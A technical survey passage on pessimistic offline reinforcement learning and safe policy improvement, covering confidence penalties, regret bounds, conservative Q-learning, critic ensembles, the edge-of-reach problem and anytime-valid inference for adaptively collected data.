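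The evidence for the method's safety is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and examined the average result and the worst 1 percent. The baseline scored 0.4 on the grid, and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data. Baseline bootstrapping avoided nearly all of these failures. A variant that could also reduce the probability of poorly tested actions did better, although it has no safety theorem. The benefit depends on the baseline. On random problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safer and had higher average results, while bootstrapping was too cautious with small datasets.

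The same experiments show that the nominal δ can be far from the actual error rate. For high-confidence policy improvement with the t-test, Laroche and colleagues tried levels from 0.1 to 1 and found the best compromise at 0.9. That setting formally allows errors on nine datasets out of ten, but it was nearly safe in practice. They also tested a method that planned for the worst model in an uncertainty set. Its safety test returned the baseline on every dataset with fewer than 50,000 trajectories, regardless of δ.

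*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) later relaxed the threshold by letting the policy change everywhere, but by less where the model is more uncertain. This keeps a safety guarantee and improves results.

### Repeated use

If a procedure errs 5 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error exceeds one half by the 14th decision. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement put the chance of any false approval over repeated rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to the number of rounds times δ. For 20 rounds at δ = 0.05, the correction raises the limit from 0.10 to an uninformative 1.

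To keep the total failure probability at 0.05 over 20 decisions, a user can set δ to 0.0025 for each. This raises the penalties on A and B by about 35 percent with bounded rewards, and makes them about four and a half times as large with Chebyshev's penalty.

How losses combine determines whether δ should depend on the number of decisions. If losses add up, δ can be chosen for each decision separately, and the best value does not change with the number of decisions. A hospital making many small, reversible choices is close to this case. If one error could end the whole enterprise, δ has to fall as decisions accumulate to limit the chance of making any error.

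Updating the baseline can also let errors accumulate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a system that adopts a new driving policy when the bootstrap lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round, so one false approval lowers the standard for later candidates, and several could add up to a large decline. The comparison also does not account for the chance that the current policy's estimate is too low. Keeping the original policy's performance as a second minimum would limit the decline, though each new test against it could still be wrong.

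## Penalties for uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's later condition. High-confidence policy improvement scores a complete plan by reweighting whole trajectories, which takes far too much data when plans are long. In Jiang and Xie's example, the records come from a policy that chooses at random between two actions at each step, so only about one record in a million follows a given 20-step plan from start to finish. Yet if the patient's condition never changes, the same records contain plenty of trials of both actions.

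Methods that score single decisions can use all of those trials. They usually assume a Markov decision process. At each step the decision maker observes a state, such as the patient's condition, and takes an action. The expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The horizon H is the number of steps. A policy assigns an action to each state, and its value function gives the expected total reward from any state onwards. In problems without a fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

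### Working backwards from the last decision

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proposes pessimistic value iteration. The algorithm assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and takes all values after that step to be zero.

1. For each state and action, estimate the expected reward plus the value of the next state, using the value function already computed for the next step.
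2. Subtract a penalty b.
3. Replace a negative result with zero, and cap the result at the number of steps left, since the true value cannot lie outside this range.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the value of the state.
5. Go back one step and repeat.

Suppose the hospital gives new patients treatment A or B, and a month later either continues or switches. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. After a month, 70 percent of the 400 patients on A and 85 percent of the 40 on B have improved. The records for the second month come from different patients. There are six state-action pairs, so with δ = 0.05 the Hoeffding penalty is √(ln(6/0.05)/(2n)), or about 1.55/√n.

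| State and action | Estimate | Trials | Penalty b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, continue | 0.90 | 400 | 0.077 | 0.823 |
| Improved, switch | 0.95 | 25 | 0.309 | 0.641 |
| Not improved, continue | 0.30 | 100 | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| Not improved, switch | 0.50 | 100 | 0.155 | 0.345 |
| New patient, A | 0.679 | 400 | 0.077 | 0.602 |
| New patient, B | 0.751 | 40 | 0.245 | 0.506 |

The estimate for A is 0.7 × 0.823 + 0.3 × 0.345, so it already includes the second month's penalties. The method chooses A, continues if the patient has improved, and switches otherwise. Without penalties, it would choose B and then switch everyone. The unpenalised estimate for the chosen plan is 0.78, 0.178 above its lower bound. That difference is the penalty on A plus the average of the second month's penalties, weighted by how many patients reach each state.

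### Twice the penalties on the best policy's path

The regret bound for a single choice, twice the penalty on the best option, has a direct counterpart here. For a given state and action, let e be the exact expected reward plus next value, computed with the method's own next-step values, minus the penalised estimate. If every unpenalised estimate is within the penalty b of the exact figure, e lies between 0 and 2b.

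1. The learned policy's true value exceeds the method's estimate of it by the expected sum of e along the learned policy's path. This sum cannot be negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on how the policy will perform.
2. In every state, the method's chosen action has at least as high an estimate as the best policy's action. The best policy's true value therefore exceeds the method's estimate by at most the expected sum of e along the best policy's path.
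3. Subtracting one from the other gives

regret ≤ 2 × (expected sum of b along the best policy's path).

If the hospital's chosen plan is the best one and the true share of patients who improve on A is 70 percent, regret is at most 0.36. If the best plan starts with B but otherwise matches the chosen plan, the limit is 0.67. Each limit holds with probability at least 0.925, because the proof needs six lower bounds and three upper bounds, one for each of the best plan's decisions.

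The first step matters most to anyone who has to use the policy, because it covers the policy the method chose. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves the same property for average reward per step over unlimited time. Where the data are too sparse for a better bound, its method assumes the next state will be the worst one.

The data need to contain the best policy's decisions, but no single record has to contain all of them. One doctor's records may show how to start a treatment and another's how to continue it, so the learned policy can outperform every doctor who contributed data. Jin and colleagues assume only that the records come from the same decision process that the policy will face. If the best policy needs an action that nobody tried, the theorem still holds, but its bound on how far the learned policy can fall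 short of the best one is large.

The penalties also have to be valid for the estimated value function in step 1 of the method. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply if that function depends on the same data. The hospital example avoids this problem by using different patients for each month, but splitting the data among H steps leaves each step with only 1/H of the records. Jin and colleagues' main method reuses the data and makes the penalty large enough to cover every value function it could produce. Chen and colleagues also reuse the data, but they compare the estimated value function with a nearly identical one that does not depend on the records for the state and action in question. This leave-one-out argument avoids most of the extra penalty.

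### Counts, and the cost of a long horizon

When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the penalty for each state-action pair depends on n, the number of times it was tried. At step h, H − h + 1 steps remain and the future reward lies between 0 and H − h + 1, so the Hoeffding penalty is (H − h + 1)√(ln(HSA/δ)/(2n)), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

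A longer horizon increases both the number of penalties and the size of each. Their sum grows roughly as H²/√n, where n is the number of times each decision was tried, while the largest possible total reward grows only as H. For example, with 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a plan that earned the full reward at every step in the data has a lower bound above zero only if n exceeds about 4 for a horizon of one step, 580 for 20 steps and 15,600 for 100 steps. These figures assume that the records are split so that the bounds are valid.

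A Bernstein penalty uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its range. Chen and colleagues give its form as

√(V/n) + 1/((1 − γ)n),

apart from constants and logarithms, where V is the variance of the estimated value of the next state. For treatment A, that value is either 0.823 or 0.345, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Maurer and Pontil's version of the bound gives a penalty of 0.068 for 400 trials, only slightly below Hoeffding's 0.077, because the second term is still large. For 40,000 trials with the same shares and values, the penalties are 0.0039 and 0.0077.

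The saving is larger over many steps. The variances along a policy's path add up to the variance of its total reward, so a very uncertain outcome at one step leaves less uncertainty for the others. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The standard deviations therefore add up to at most H^1.5/2, and the penalties to about H^1.5/√n instead of H²/√n. With 20 steps, this cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 20.

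The number of observations for each decision in a dataset of size N depends on the coefficient C*. For a single choice, C* was 1 divided by the best option's share of the data. In a sequential problem, it is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy uses a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that supplies 1 percent of the data, C* is at least 10. A state that takes up a share d of the best policy's time has about Nd/C* or more relevant observations. If n is the number of relevant observations in each state, averaging 1/√n over the best policy's path gives at most √(SC*/N), with equality if the policy visits all S states equally often.

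Together these give the result that Chen and colleagues present for Bernstein penalties. Apart from constants and logarithms, a regret of at most ε requires

N = SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²)

observations, and no method can manage with fewer on every problem with the same S, C* and γ. With 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.95 and a target regret of 1 out of a possible total of 20, N is 1.6 million. The theorem holds at every level of accuracy, even when the data are too few to estimate the transition probabilities well. It requires only "sufficiently large" constants, however, so users still have to decide how large to make the penalty.

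Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement for cases where C* overstates the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, the data are spread evenly over all 400 pairs, and the best policy stays almost entirely in one state. C* is then about 400, even though the data contain every pair. The refined coefficient caps each state's share of the best policy's time at 1/S, which lowers the coefficient to 4 and the required N by a factor of 100.

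### Features that states share

A table is useless when almost every patient is different. Jin and colleagues therefore also study linear problems, in which d known features of a state and action determine the expected reward and the next-state probabilities through unknown weights. A regression estimates the reward plus next value from the feature vector φ. The penalty is

b = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all observations at that step, plus the identity matrix. Vectors φ with equal penalties form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, which explains the name elliptical penalty. If each pair has a feature of its own, the square root is 1/√(n + 1), so the table is a special case.

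Suppose 100 records have features (1, 0) and four have (0, 1). The square root is 0.10 for the first kind of action and 0.45 for the second. For an untried action with features (0.7, 0.7), it is 0.32, nearly all of it due to the second feature. Because the linear model lets us judge an untried action from related ones, the data need to cover every combination of features that the best policy's actions use, but not every one of those actions.

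With K trajectories, Jin and colleagues set the multiplier β to c·dH√ln(2dHK/δ), where c is an unspecified constant. If the data cover the best policy's path well, regret is at most proportional to d^1.5·H²/√K, up to a logarithmic factor. If the path uses only a few feature directions, the exponent of d falls to 1. Splitting the trajectories among the steps reduces β from about dH to √d·H, but each step then has only K/H trajectories, which makes the square root that β multiplies about √H times as large. By this calculation, splitting helps only if there are more features than steps.

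Jin and colleagues also prove that for any method there is a linear problem and a dataset on which expected regret is at least a constant times the sum of the square roots along the best policy's path. The upper bound is therefore too large by at most a factor of about β. This gap is considerable when d and H are large, but the lower bound shows that the best policy's path is the right place to measure the data. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), later pessimistic methods reach the optimal sample size in the linear case and with more general function classes.

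### Planning for the worst value function that fits

With a neural network, it is hard to compute a valid penalty for every state. Subtracting one error bound from the estimated value of the whole policy avoids the need for per-state penalties, but Jiang and Xie point out that this bound depends on how well the data support the policy's path. In a bandit problem, the action counts measure this support, but in a sequential problem it depends on which states the policy would reach, and so on the unknown transition probabilities.

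The alternative is the worst-case rule, which for each policy keeps every value function consistent with the data. A policy's true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state and action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows under the policy.

1. For each candidate function f, compute the average squared difference between f at the observed state and action and the observed reward plus discounted f at the next state.
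2. Find the function in the class that best predicts those same rewards plus next values, and subtract its average squared error. Even the true value function has a positive error in step 1, because the next state is random, and this subtraction removes the random part.
3. Keep f if the remainder is within a tolerance proportional to M² ln(FP/δ)/n. Here M is the largest possible total reward, F the number of functions in the class, P the number of policies and n the number of observations.
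4. Give the policy the lowest value that any remaining function assigns to it.

The method then chooses the policy with the highest score. Compared with any policy π in the class, its regret is at most a constant times

(M/(1 − γ))√(C ln(FP/δ)/n),

where C measures how well the data support π. As with C*, nobody has to know C to run the method. The data may support other policies badly, because a policy with thin support will have some very low values among its remaining functions.

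Besides good data, this result requires a function class that contains the true value function of every candidate policy. For π, the class must also contain the exact Bellman update of each of its functions, a condition called Bellman completeness. Adding functions to the class can break this condition, because the class may not contain their updates. If the class fails these conditions, the lower bounds may be false or too low to be useful.

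Jiang and Xie describe a similar method for models of the decision process. It keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the highest and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. The number of policies no longer enters the bound, because the set of models does not depend on the policy. A variant maximises the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. As long as the set contains the true model, the chosen policy is never worse than the reference. The baseline rules for choosing δ have the same aim, but here the policy can change without passing a separate test.

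Finding the worst function for each policy is a difficult optimisation problem. Jiang and Xie present an algorithm that alternates between finding the worst function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions that have scored well under the functions found so far. After T rounds, it picks one of the T policies at random. The optimisation error shrinks as 1/√T, so more computation can make it negligible, but the algorithm needs Bellman completeness for every policy it might produce. Each search for the worst function is a standard convex problem when the functions are linear, but there is no reliable way to do it for neural networks.

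### A whole policy can be less uncertain than its parts

Penalizing each state separately amounts to assuming that the worst case happens in all states at once, but a single set of weights may not be able to produce all those worst cases. Suppose a treatment has a common effect and an age effect that helps young patients as much as it harms old ones. Half of the patients are young, and the features are (1, 1) for the young and (1, −1) for the old. The data determine the common effect well and the age effect hardly at all, with 100 and 1 on the diagonal of Λ.

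The elliptical square root is then about 1.0 for each group, and so is its average. But the treatment's average value across all patients does not depend on the age effect, because the average feature vector is (1, 0). The elliptical square root for that vector is 0.1, so a constraint on the whole policy lowers the treatment's estimated value by about a tenth as much as separate penalties do. Li and colleagues prove for single decisions that the whole-policy bound is never larger than the bound from separate penalties when both use the same multiplier, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length.

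Jiang and Xie make the corresponding point for sequential problems, where pessimistic value iteration needs data in every feature direction that the best policy uses, while the method that keeps all consistent value functions needs data only in the direction of that policy's average features. But separate penalties have the advantage of giving a valid bound for each starting state. A hospital that used the whole-policy bound would have to recalculate it if the mix of patients' ages changed, and could still be treating one group badly.

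The shape of the confidence set also affects the penalty. Li and colleagues compare sets that limit the error in the d weights by different norms, after rescaling each direction according to the amount of data. Their regret bound for the p-norm is

d^(1/p) × √(8 ln(d/δ)/n) × ‖v‖_q,

where v is the best policy's average feature vector after the inverse rescaling and 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = 2 the set is a ball, which limits the sum of squared errors. With p = ∞ it is a box, which limits each error separately.

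Suppose d is 100 and v has length 1. Without the middle factor, which is the same for every norm, the ball's bound is 10 whatever the direction of v. The box's bound is also 10 if v is spread evenly over all coordinates, but only 1 if v lies along one of them. A ball large enough to allow for an ordinary error in each of the 100 coordinates also contains weights with the whole error in a single coordinate, and these are the worst case when v lies along that coordinate. The box excludes these weights, and its bound is never larger than the ball's.

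In this setting, the squared-error test for value functions corresponds to the ball, and separate lower bounds for each entry of a table correspond to the box. Li and colleagues prove that the box is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, on every problem class they consider, where each class limits the size of v in a different norm. The ball is optimal only on some of these classes. These theorems cover single decisions, so they do not establish which shape is best for a long sequence of decisions.

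### Limits that more caution cannot remove

Jiang and Xie report that, without Bellman completeness, it is not enough in general to assume that the function class contains the right value function. Some problems then need an unmanageable amount of data whatever penalty is used, even if the task is only to estimate one policy's value and the data cover that policy well.

It remains open whether an assumption weaker than completeness would be enough with richer data. *A Tutorial* (2025) conjectures that it is sufficient to have complete trajectories that support one good policy and a function class that contains the value function of every policy, but reports finding no theoretical work on this combination.

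Changing the objective can also invalidate the proofs. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) applies a similar penalised method to an objective that accounts for risk at every step. The existing analyses do not apply directly, because they rely on rewards adding up over time and on expectations being linear. Someone who wants to avoid rare disasters therefore cannot simply reuse the penalties for expected reward.

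*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* reports that pessimism can reduce regret at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n if the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. This regret is measured on the penalized objective, so a policy with low regret can still earn much less reward than the reward-maximizing policy if that policy differs greatly from the reference.

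## Why practitioners tune the penalty instead of computing it

Take a problem with 50 states, four actions and 20 steps, where each step pays between 0 and 1. Suppose the data contain 100 samples of every state-action pair at every step, 400,000 in all, and δ is 0.05. A Hoeffding penalty that allows for the full range of total reward is

20 × √(ln(20 × 50 × 4/0.05)/(2 × 100)) ≈ 4.75

at each step and 95 over the horizon, although no policy can earn more than 20. Bringing the total down to 2 would take about 226,000 samples per pair at each step.

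With penalties this large, pessimistic value iteration gives every action a value of zero, so it cannot rank them. Its estimate at the last step is at most 1, so subtracting 4.75 gives a negative number, which the method replaces with zero. The same happens at every earlier step. Allowing only for the rewards still to come, as in the earlier formula for tables, reduces the total to 50, but every action in the first 13 steps still has a value of zero, even if the data show full reward everywhere.

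### Why the total is so large

For a plan chosen in advance, the standard error of the estimated total reward is at most about 1, because the variance of the total is at most 100 and each estimate uses 100 samples. Subtracting 2 from the estimate would then give a false lower bound only about 2 percent of the time.

Covering all 4,000 combinations of step, state and action at once raises the deduction to 4.75 standard errors. Assuming the largest possible variance at every step multiplies this by √20. Adding up the errors as if they all had the same sign multiplies it by √20 again, to 95 standard errors, although independent errors would partly cancel.

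A Bernstein penalty does not help with only 100 samples, because the term in Maurer and Pontil's version that does not depend on the variance is already about 5.6 per step. It is also hard to avoid treating the errors as if they had the same sign, because a planner that favors high estimates tends to pick a plan whose errors are mostly upward.

Even a recent theoretical bound with explicit constants is far larger than the measured losses. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies a pessimistic method whose objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. When that penalty is large enough, the method needs close to the minimum possible amount of data, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Liu also calculates the constants, which Jin and colleagues, for example, leave unspecified. On one simulated family of problems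 with 4 million samples, the bound on the method's loss is at least 34,000 times the loss from keeping the reference policy. At least 360 billion samples would be needed to bring the bound below that loss, yet the method's measured losses are far below the reference policy's.

The bounds are much better at predicting how losses grow with the horizon H. The predicted growth on this family is H³ with a Hoeffding penalty and H² with a Bernstein penalty, and the measured exponents are 3.06 and 2.16. But planning without a penalty did better than planning with either one, so these simulations don't show that the penalty is needed.

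Liu also constructs a counterpart to the earlier bandit examples, with one well-tried action and so many rare ones that each rare action has about one sample. The unpenalised planner loses at least about 9 percent of the largest possible total reward on average, however large the dataset, while the pessimistic method's loss tends to zero as the dataset grows. Even in this example, the proven bound on its loss falls below the reference policy's loss only at about 32 million samples.

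### Disagreement between learned models

Well before these calculations, researchers who used neural networks were setting the penalty's size by experiment. In one approach, they train several networks on the same data to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy in short simulated runs of these networks. From each simulated reward they subtract λ times a measure of the networks' uncertainty, often how much their predictions differ. In the theory behind MOPO, a well-known 2020 method of this kind, the penalty is based on the distance between the learned and true dynamics. Researchers can't compute that distance without knowing the true dynamics, so they use the uncertainty measure instead.

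In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues tested six such measures on simulated walking robots. They trained the networks on data from one policy and compared each measure with the actual prediction errors on data from other policies. The standard deviation across the ensemble of networks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error. On simulated runs in which a policy had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, the correlation was still 0.79 for one robot (Hopper) but 0.61 for another (HalfCheetah). Two of the six measures were nearly unrelated to the error on HalfCheetah.

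These correlations show that the better measures rank errors fairly well. A confidence bound also needs the right scale, which rank correlation cannot test because multiplying a penalty by 100 leaves the correlation unchanged. The ensemble's standard deviation was also better at detecting large prediction errors than at detecting distance from the data, and some points far from the data received small penalties. Those small penalties are harmless where the networks generalise correctly but dangerous where they all make the same mistake, because their agreement keeps the penalty small despite the error.

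The original MOPO experiments tried λ = 1 and λ = 5. When Lu and colleagues searched more widely, the best values of λ on 12 datasets ranged from 0.21 to 39. Part of this range comes from differences between uncertainty measures, some of which grow with the number of networks. But even among the six datasets where the search selected the ensemble's standard deviation, λ ranged from 0.99 to 37.

The search also set the length of the simulated runs and the number of networks. It raised the average score from 34 to 65, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. A single configuration for all datasets, which adjusted λ automatically during training, scored 49.

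### The weight in conservative Q-learning

A critic is a network that estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that trains the critic to match the observed reward plus the estimated value at the next step, and adds a penalty to the training objective. To compute the penalty, the method takes the critic's average value for the policy's preferred actions minus its average value for the actions in the data, and multiplies the difference by a weight α (unrelated to the failure probability in conformal methods). Minimising the penalty lowers the critic's values for the preferred actions and raises its values for the actions in the data.

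Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a table of states and actions, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ if, in every state, α exceeds

C·R/((1 − γ)·D·√n).

Here R is the largest reward, n is the number of visits to the state, and C is a constant that depends on δ and the noise. D measures how far the policy's action probabilities depart from the behaviour policy's. If the policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, D is 1. In that case, with C = R = 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 100, α must exceed 10.

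With two actions, if the policy takes one of them 55 percent of the time instead of 50, D is 0.01 and α must exceed 1,000. If the two policies agree exactly in some state, the added term is zero on average there and cannot offset sampling error, so no finite α is enough for this proof.

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used either a fixed α of 5 for robot control or one adjusted automatically during training. On Atari games, they used an α of 1 with a tenth of the data and 4 with a hundredth. The theorem implies that, all else equal, α must be about 3.2 times as large when there is a tenth as much data. The fourfold increase is close to that, but the values themselves do not come from the formula.

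The self-adjusting version replaces α with a target τ for the difference between the two average values. If the difference exceeds τ, α rises. This still leaves a number to choose:

- With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the critic's values fell to about minus one million.
- With τ = 10, some values on human demonstration data diverged to more than a million.
- With τ = 5, the values on the demonstration data were lower bounds.

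In one maze task, the self-adjusting version with a suitable τ reached the goal in 53 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for α = 5.

### The smallest of several critics

Another common method trains N critics and uses the smallest of their estimates. It has no explicit penalty coefficient, but N acts as one. If the critics' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the smallest is on average 0.56s below the mean for N = 2, 1.54s for N = 10 and 3.04s for N = 500. Increasing N therefore has the same average effect as increasing a multiplier on s.

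Kumar and colleagues compared the smallest estimate with the policy's true value on several Hopper datasets. The table shows how much the estimate exceeded the true value on two of them.

| Critics N | Hidden coefficient | Excess, medium-expert data | Excess, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3,710,000 | 15,000,000 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2,930,000 | 59,930 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 320,000 | 8,920 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 24,050 | 2,470 |

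Adding critics helped, but 20 were far too few to give a lower bound. When all the critics share a large upward error, the differences between them are too small to correct it. On the same datasets, conservative Q-learning underestimated the true value by 43 and 11.

How the critics are trained matters as much as N. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two procedures. With shared targets, every critic learns from the same sum of the reward and a lowered estimate of the next value. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next value, and the penalty is applied only at the end, based on the spread of the trained critics.

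Shared targets can turn the penalty into a bonus, even though they apply it at every step. A network's values are linked, so lowering one can raise another, much as a line fitted to a few points can rise at one end when a point at the other end moves down. A penalty passed back through these links can therefore change sign. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive this for very wide networks and show that it cannot happen with independent targets, where the penalty is a standard deviation and so never negative. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random data, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

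The difference was also large in practice. In maze tasks that require combining parts of different recorded paths, shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics. On one of the largest mazes, independent targets scored 47 with 4 critics and 73 with 64, while the best earlier method had scored 40.

The multiplier still needed tuning, and the best settings in the mazes subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations. If the spread of the critics were a correct standard error and the errors were normal, 4 standard deviations would correspond to a failure probability of about 0.00003, and 8 to less than one in a trillion. Since anyone is unlikely to want such levels for a maze, the spread probably understates the error or the deduction helps training in some other way. Ghasemipour and colleagues also add a term like the one in conservative Q-learning when the data contain few poor actions,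 because there is then too little evidence about those actions to make the critics' estimates differ.

### Performance can collapse with a perfect model

A penalty that bounds model error should be unnecessary when the model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones and changing nothing else. This reduced both the uncertainty about the dynamics and the penalties to zero.

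| Robot and data | Score, learned model with penalty | Score, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |

The cause is that the simulated runs are short. These methods start each run from a recorded state and end it after a few steps to stop model errors from building up. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call "edge-of-reach" states, can be reached only on the last step. Training uses their values to judge the previous action but never corrects those values, because no run continues from there. The policy then learns to choose actions that lead to states whose values happen to be too high, and the error spreads back to the values of all the other states.

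Two checks supported this explanation. In the robot tasks, model errors could explain the exploding values only if the simulated rewards were around 100 million, but the rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with known dynamics, supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, restored good performance.

The usual penalties help because the learned model tends to be more uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common. When Sims and colleagues replaced the model-error penalty with the smallest value estimate from several critics, the method scored over 100 on both medium-expert datasets in the table where the usual method had collapsed. This change addresses the actual fault, but it brings back the number of critics, N, as a hidden coefficient.

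Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Where models are poor, the penalty may have to address both problems, and the researchers leave open how to balance them.

### Is only the scale wrong?

One possible explanation for the tuning is that theory gives the right shape of penalty but the wrong scale. Liu's simulations support this explanation for small tables, where the measured growth with the horizon is close to the predicted growth. It is also consistent with the larger α used in conservative Q-learning when there was less data, and with the correlations between ensemble disagreement and model error.

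If the scale were the only problem, a single multiplier should work reasonably well across similar datasets. But the best λ was about 1 on one Walker2d dataset and 37 on one Hopper dataset, with the same uncertainty measure and simulated runs of about 40 steps. The edge-of-reach results are even harder to explain, since removing both the model error and its penalty should not ruin a policy.

Unlike a confidence bound, the penalty in conservative Q-learning does not depend on the number of trials. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, the method maximises the estimated return minus a multiple of D, which measures how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy. D depends only on how often the behaviour policy takes each action relative to the others. For a fixed α, an action with 10 trials out of 100 receives the same penalty as one with 10,000 out of 100,000,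 although its average is far less certain. The method keeps the policy close to the data, which is often sensible, but the justification is not a confidence bound.

For small tables, it is reasonable to treat a tuned multiplier as a correction to a loose bound. With neural networks, however, much of the penalty's benefit on these benchmarks seems to come from stabilising training and discouraging unfamiliar actions, so a value of λ that works well is poor evidence of how uncertain the model is.

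### The guarantee that tuning gives up

If someone reduces the total penalty in the opening example from 95 to 2 because the resulting policy performs well, the penalised estimate is no longer a proven lower bound on that policy's value. A penalty of 2 would be enough for a policy chosen in advance, but nobody has shown that it is enough for the policy the method picks. The regret bound is no longer guaranteed either.

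Tuning also needs a way to compare settings. Running each policy is easy with a simulated robot, but in a hospital it means treating patients with each one. With 20 settings, 200 new patients for each and δ = 0.05, the lower bound Hoeffding's inequality gives on the chosen policy's true recovery rate is 0.12 below the observed rate. That guarantee comes from the data on the 4,000 new patients and would hold whatever penalty produced the policies.

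Kumar and colleagues chose τ without such trials by looking only at the critic's values on the recorded data. This check can reveal that the values have diverged, but it cannot confirm that a plausible value is below the true one. Conformal methods use held-out records to calibrate a multiplier, but those records contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took.

A user can instead tune freely on part of the data and test the resulting policy on the rest, as in high-confidence policy improvement. The test is valid no matter how the policy was tuned, but when plans are long, there will often be too little data to justify replacing the old policy.

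## Bounds that stay valid when data are collected adaptively

Hoeffding's inequality requires that the number of trials not depend on the results, but in practice it often does. An analyst may check the data every week and stop as soon as one option looks better, or an algorithm may give more trials to the options that are doing well. In either case, a confidence bound from the usual formula can fail with probability much greater than δ.

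### Stopping when the result looks good

Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated a survey in which people chose at random between pairs of political candidates, so no candidate attribute had any effect. They ran an ordinary test at the 5 percent level after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35 percent of the simulations, at least one of these 241 tests found an effect. Testing more often produces more false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) repeated two standard tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, and reported 64 and 57 false alarms in 100 simulations.

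*Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the error rate can reach 100 percent if the sample can grow without limit. Each interval alone has only a 5 percent chance of missing the true mean, but the sample average keeps fluctuating, and with enough data it will at some point be any chosen number of standard errors from the true mean.

Stopping also biases the average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the example of trying an option until its first success. If the true success rate is 0.5, the recorded success rate is 0.69 on average, because half of the records consist of one successful trial.

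### When earlier results decide what to try next

Giving more trials to promising options usually biases averages downwards. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) work through a case where two options are tried once each and a third trial goes to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. Suppose both options succeed half of the time. If option 1 succeeds at first, it always gets another trial, and its expected average drops from 1 to 0.75. If it fails while option 2 succeeds, it is not tried again and its average stays at 0. Over all cases, the expected average of option 1 is 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

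Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of bias:

bias = −Cov(average, n)/E[n],

where n is the option's number of trials. In the three-trial example, high averages go with long records, so the bias is negative. When we stop at the first success, high averages go with short records and the bias is positive. Choosing the option with the highest average adds a further upward bias, so the net bias of the chosen option can have either sign.

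A downward bias can cause harm even when the goal is a lower bound. A good option that starts badly can end up with both a low average and few observations, and a lower-bound rule penalizes it for both.

### From a fair bet to a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence allows repeated looks at the data because its intervals, one for each sample size, are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. It is usually constructed by imagining bets against each possible value of the mean. Suppose the results are normally distributed with variance 1, and let m be a candidate for their mean.

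1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each result x, multiplies it by e^(λ(x − m) − λ²/2). With a positive λ, wealth tends to grow if the results exceed m. If m is the true mean, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Wealth that is never negative and has this property is a nonnegative martingale.
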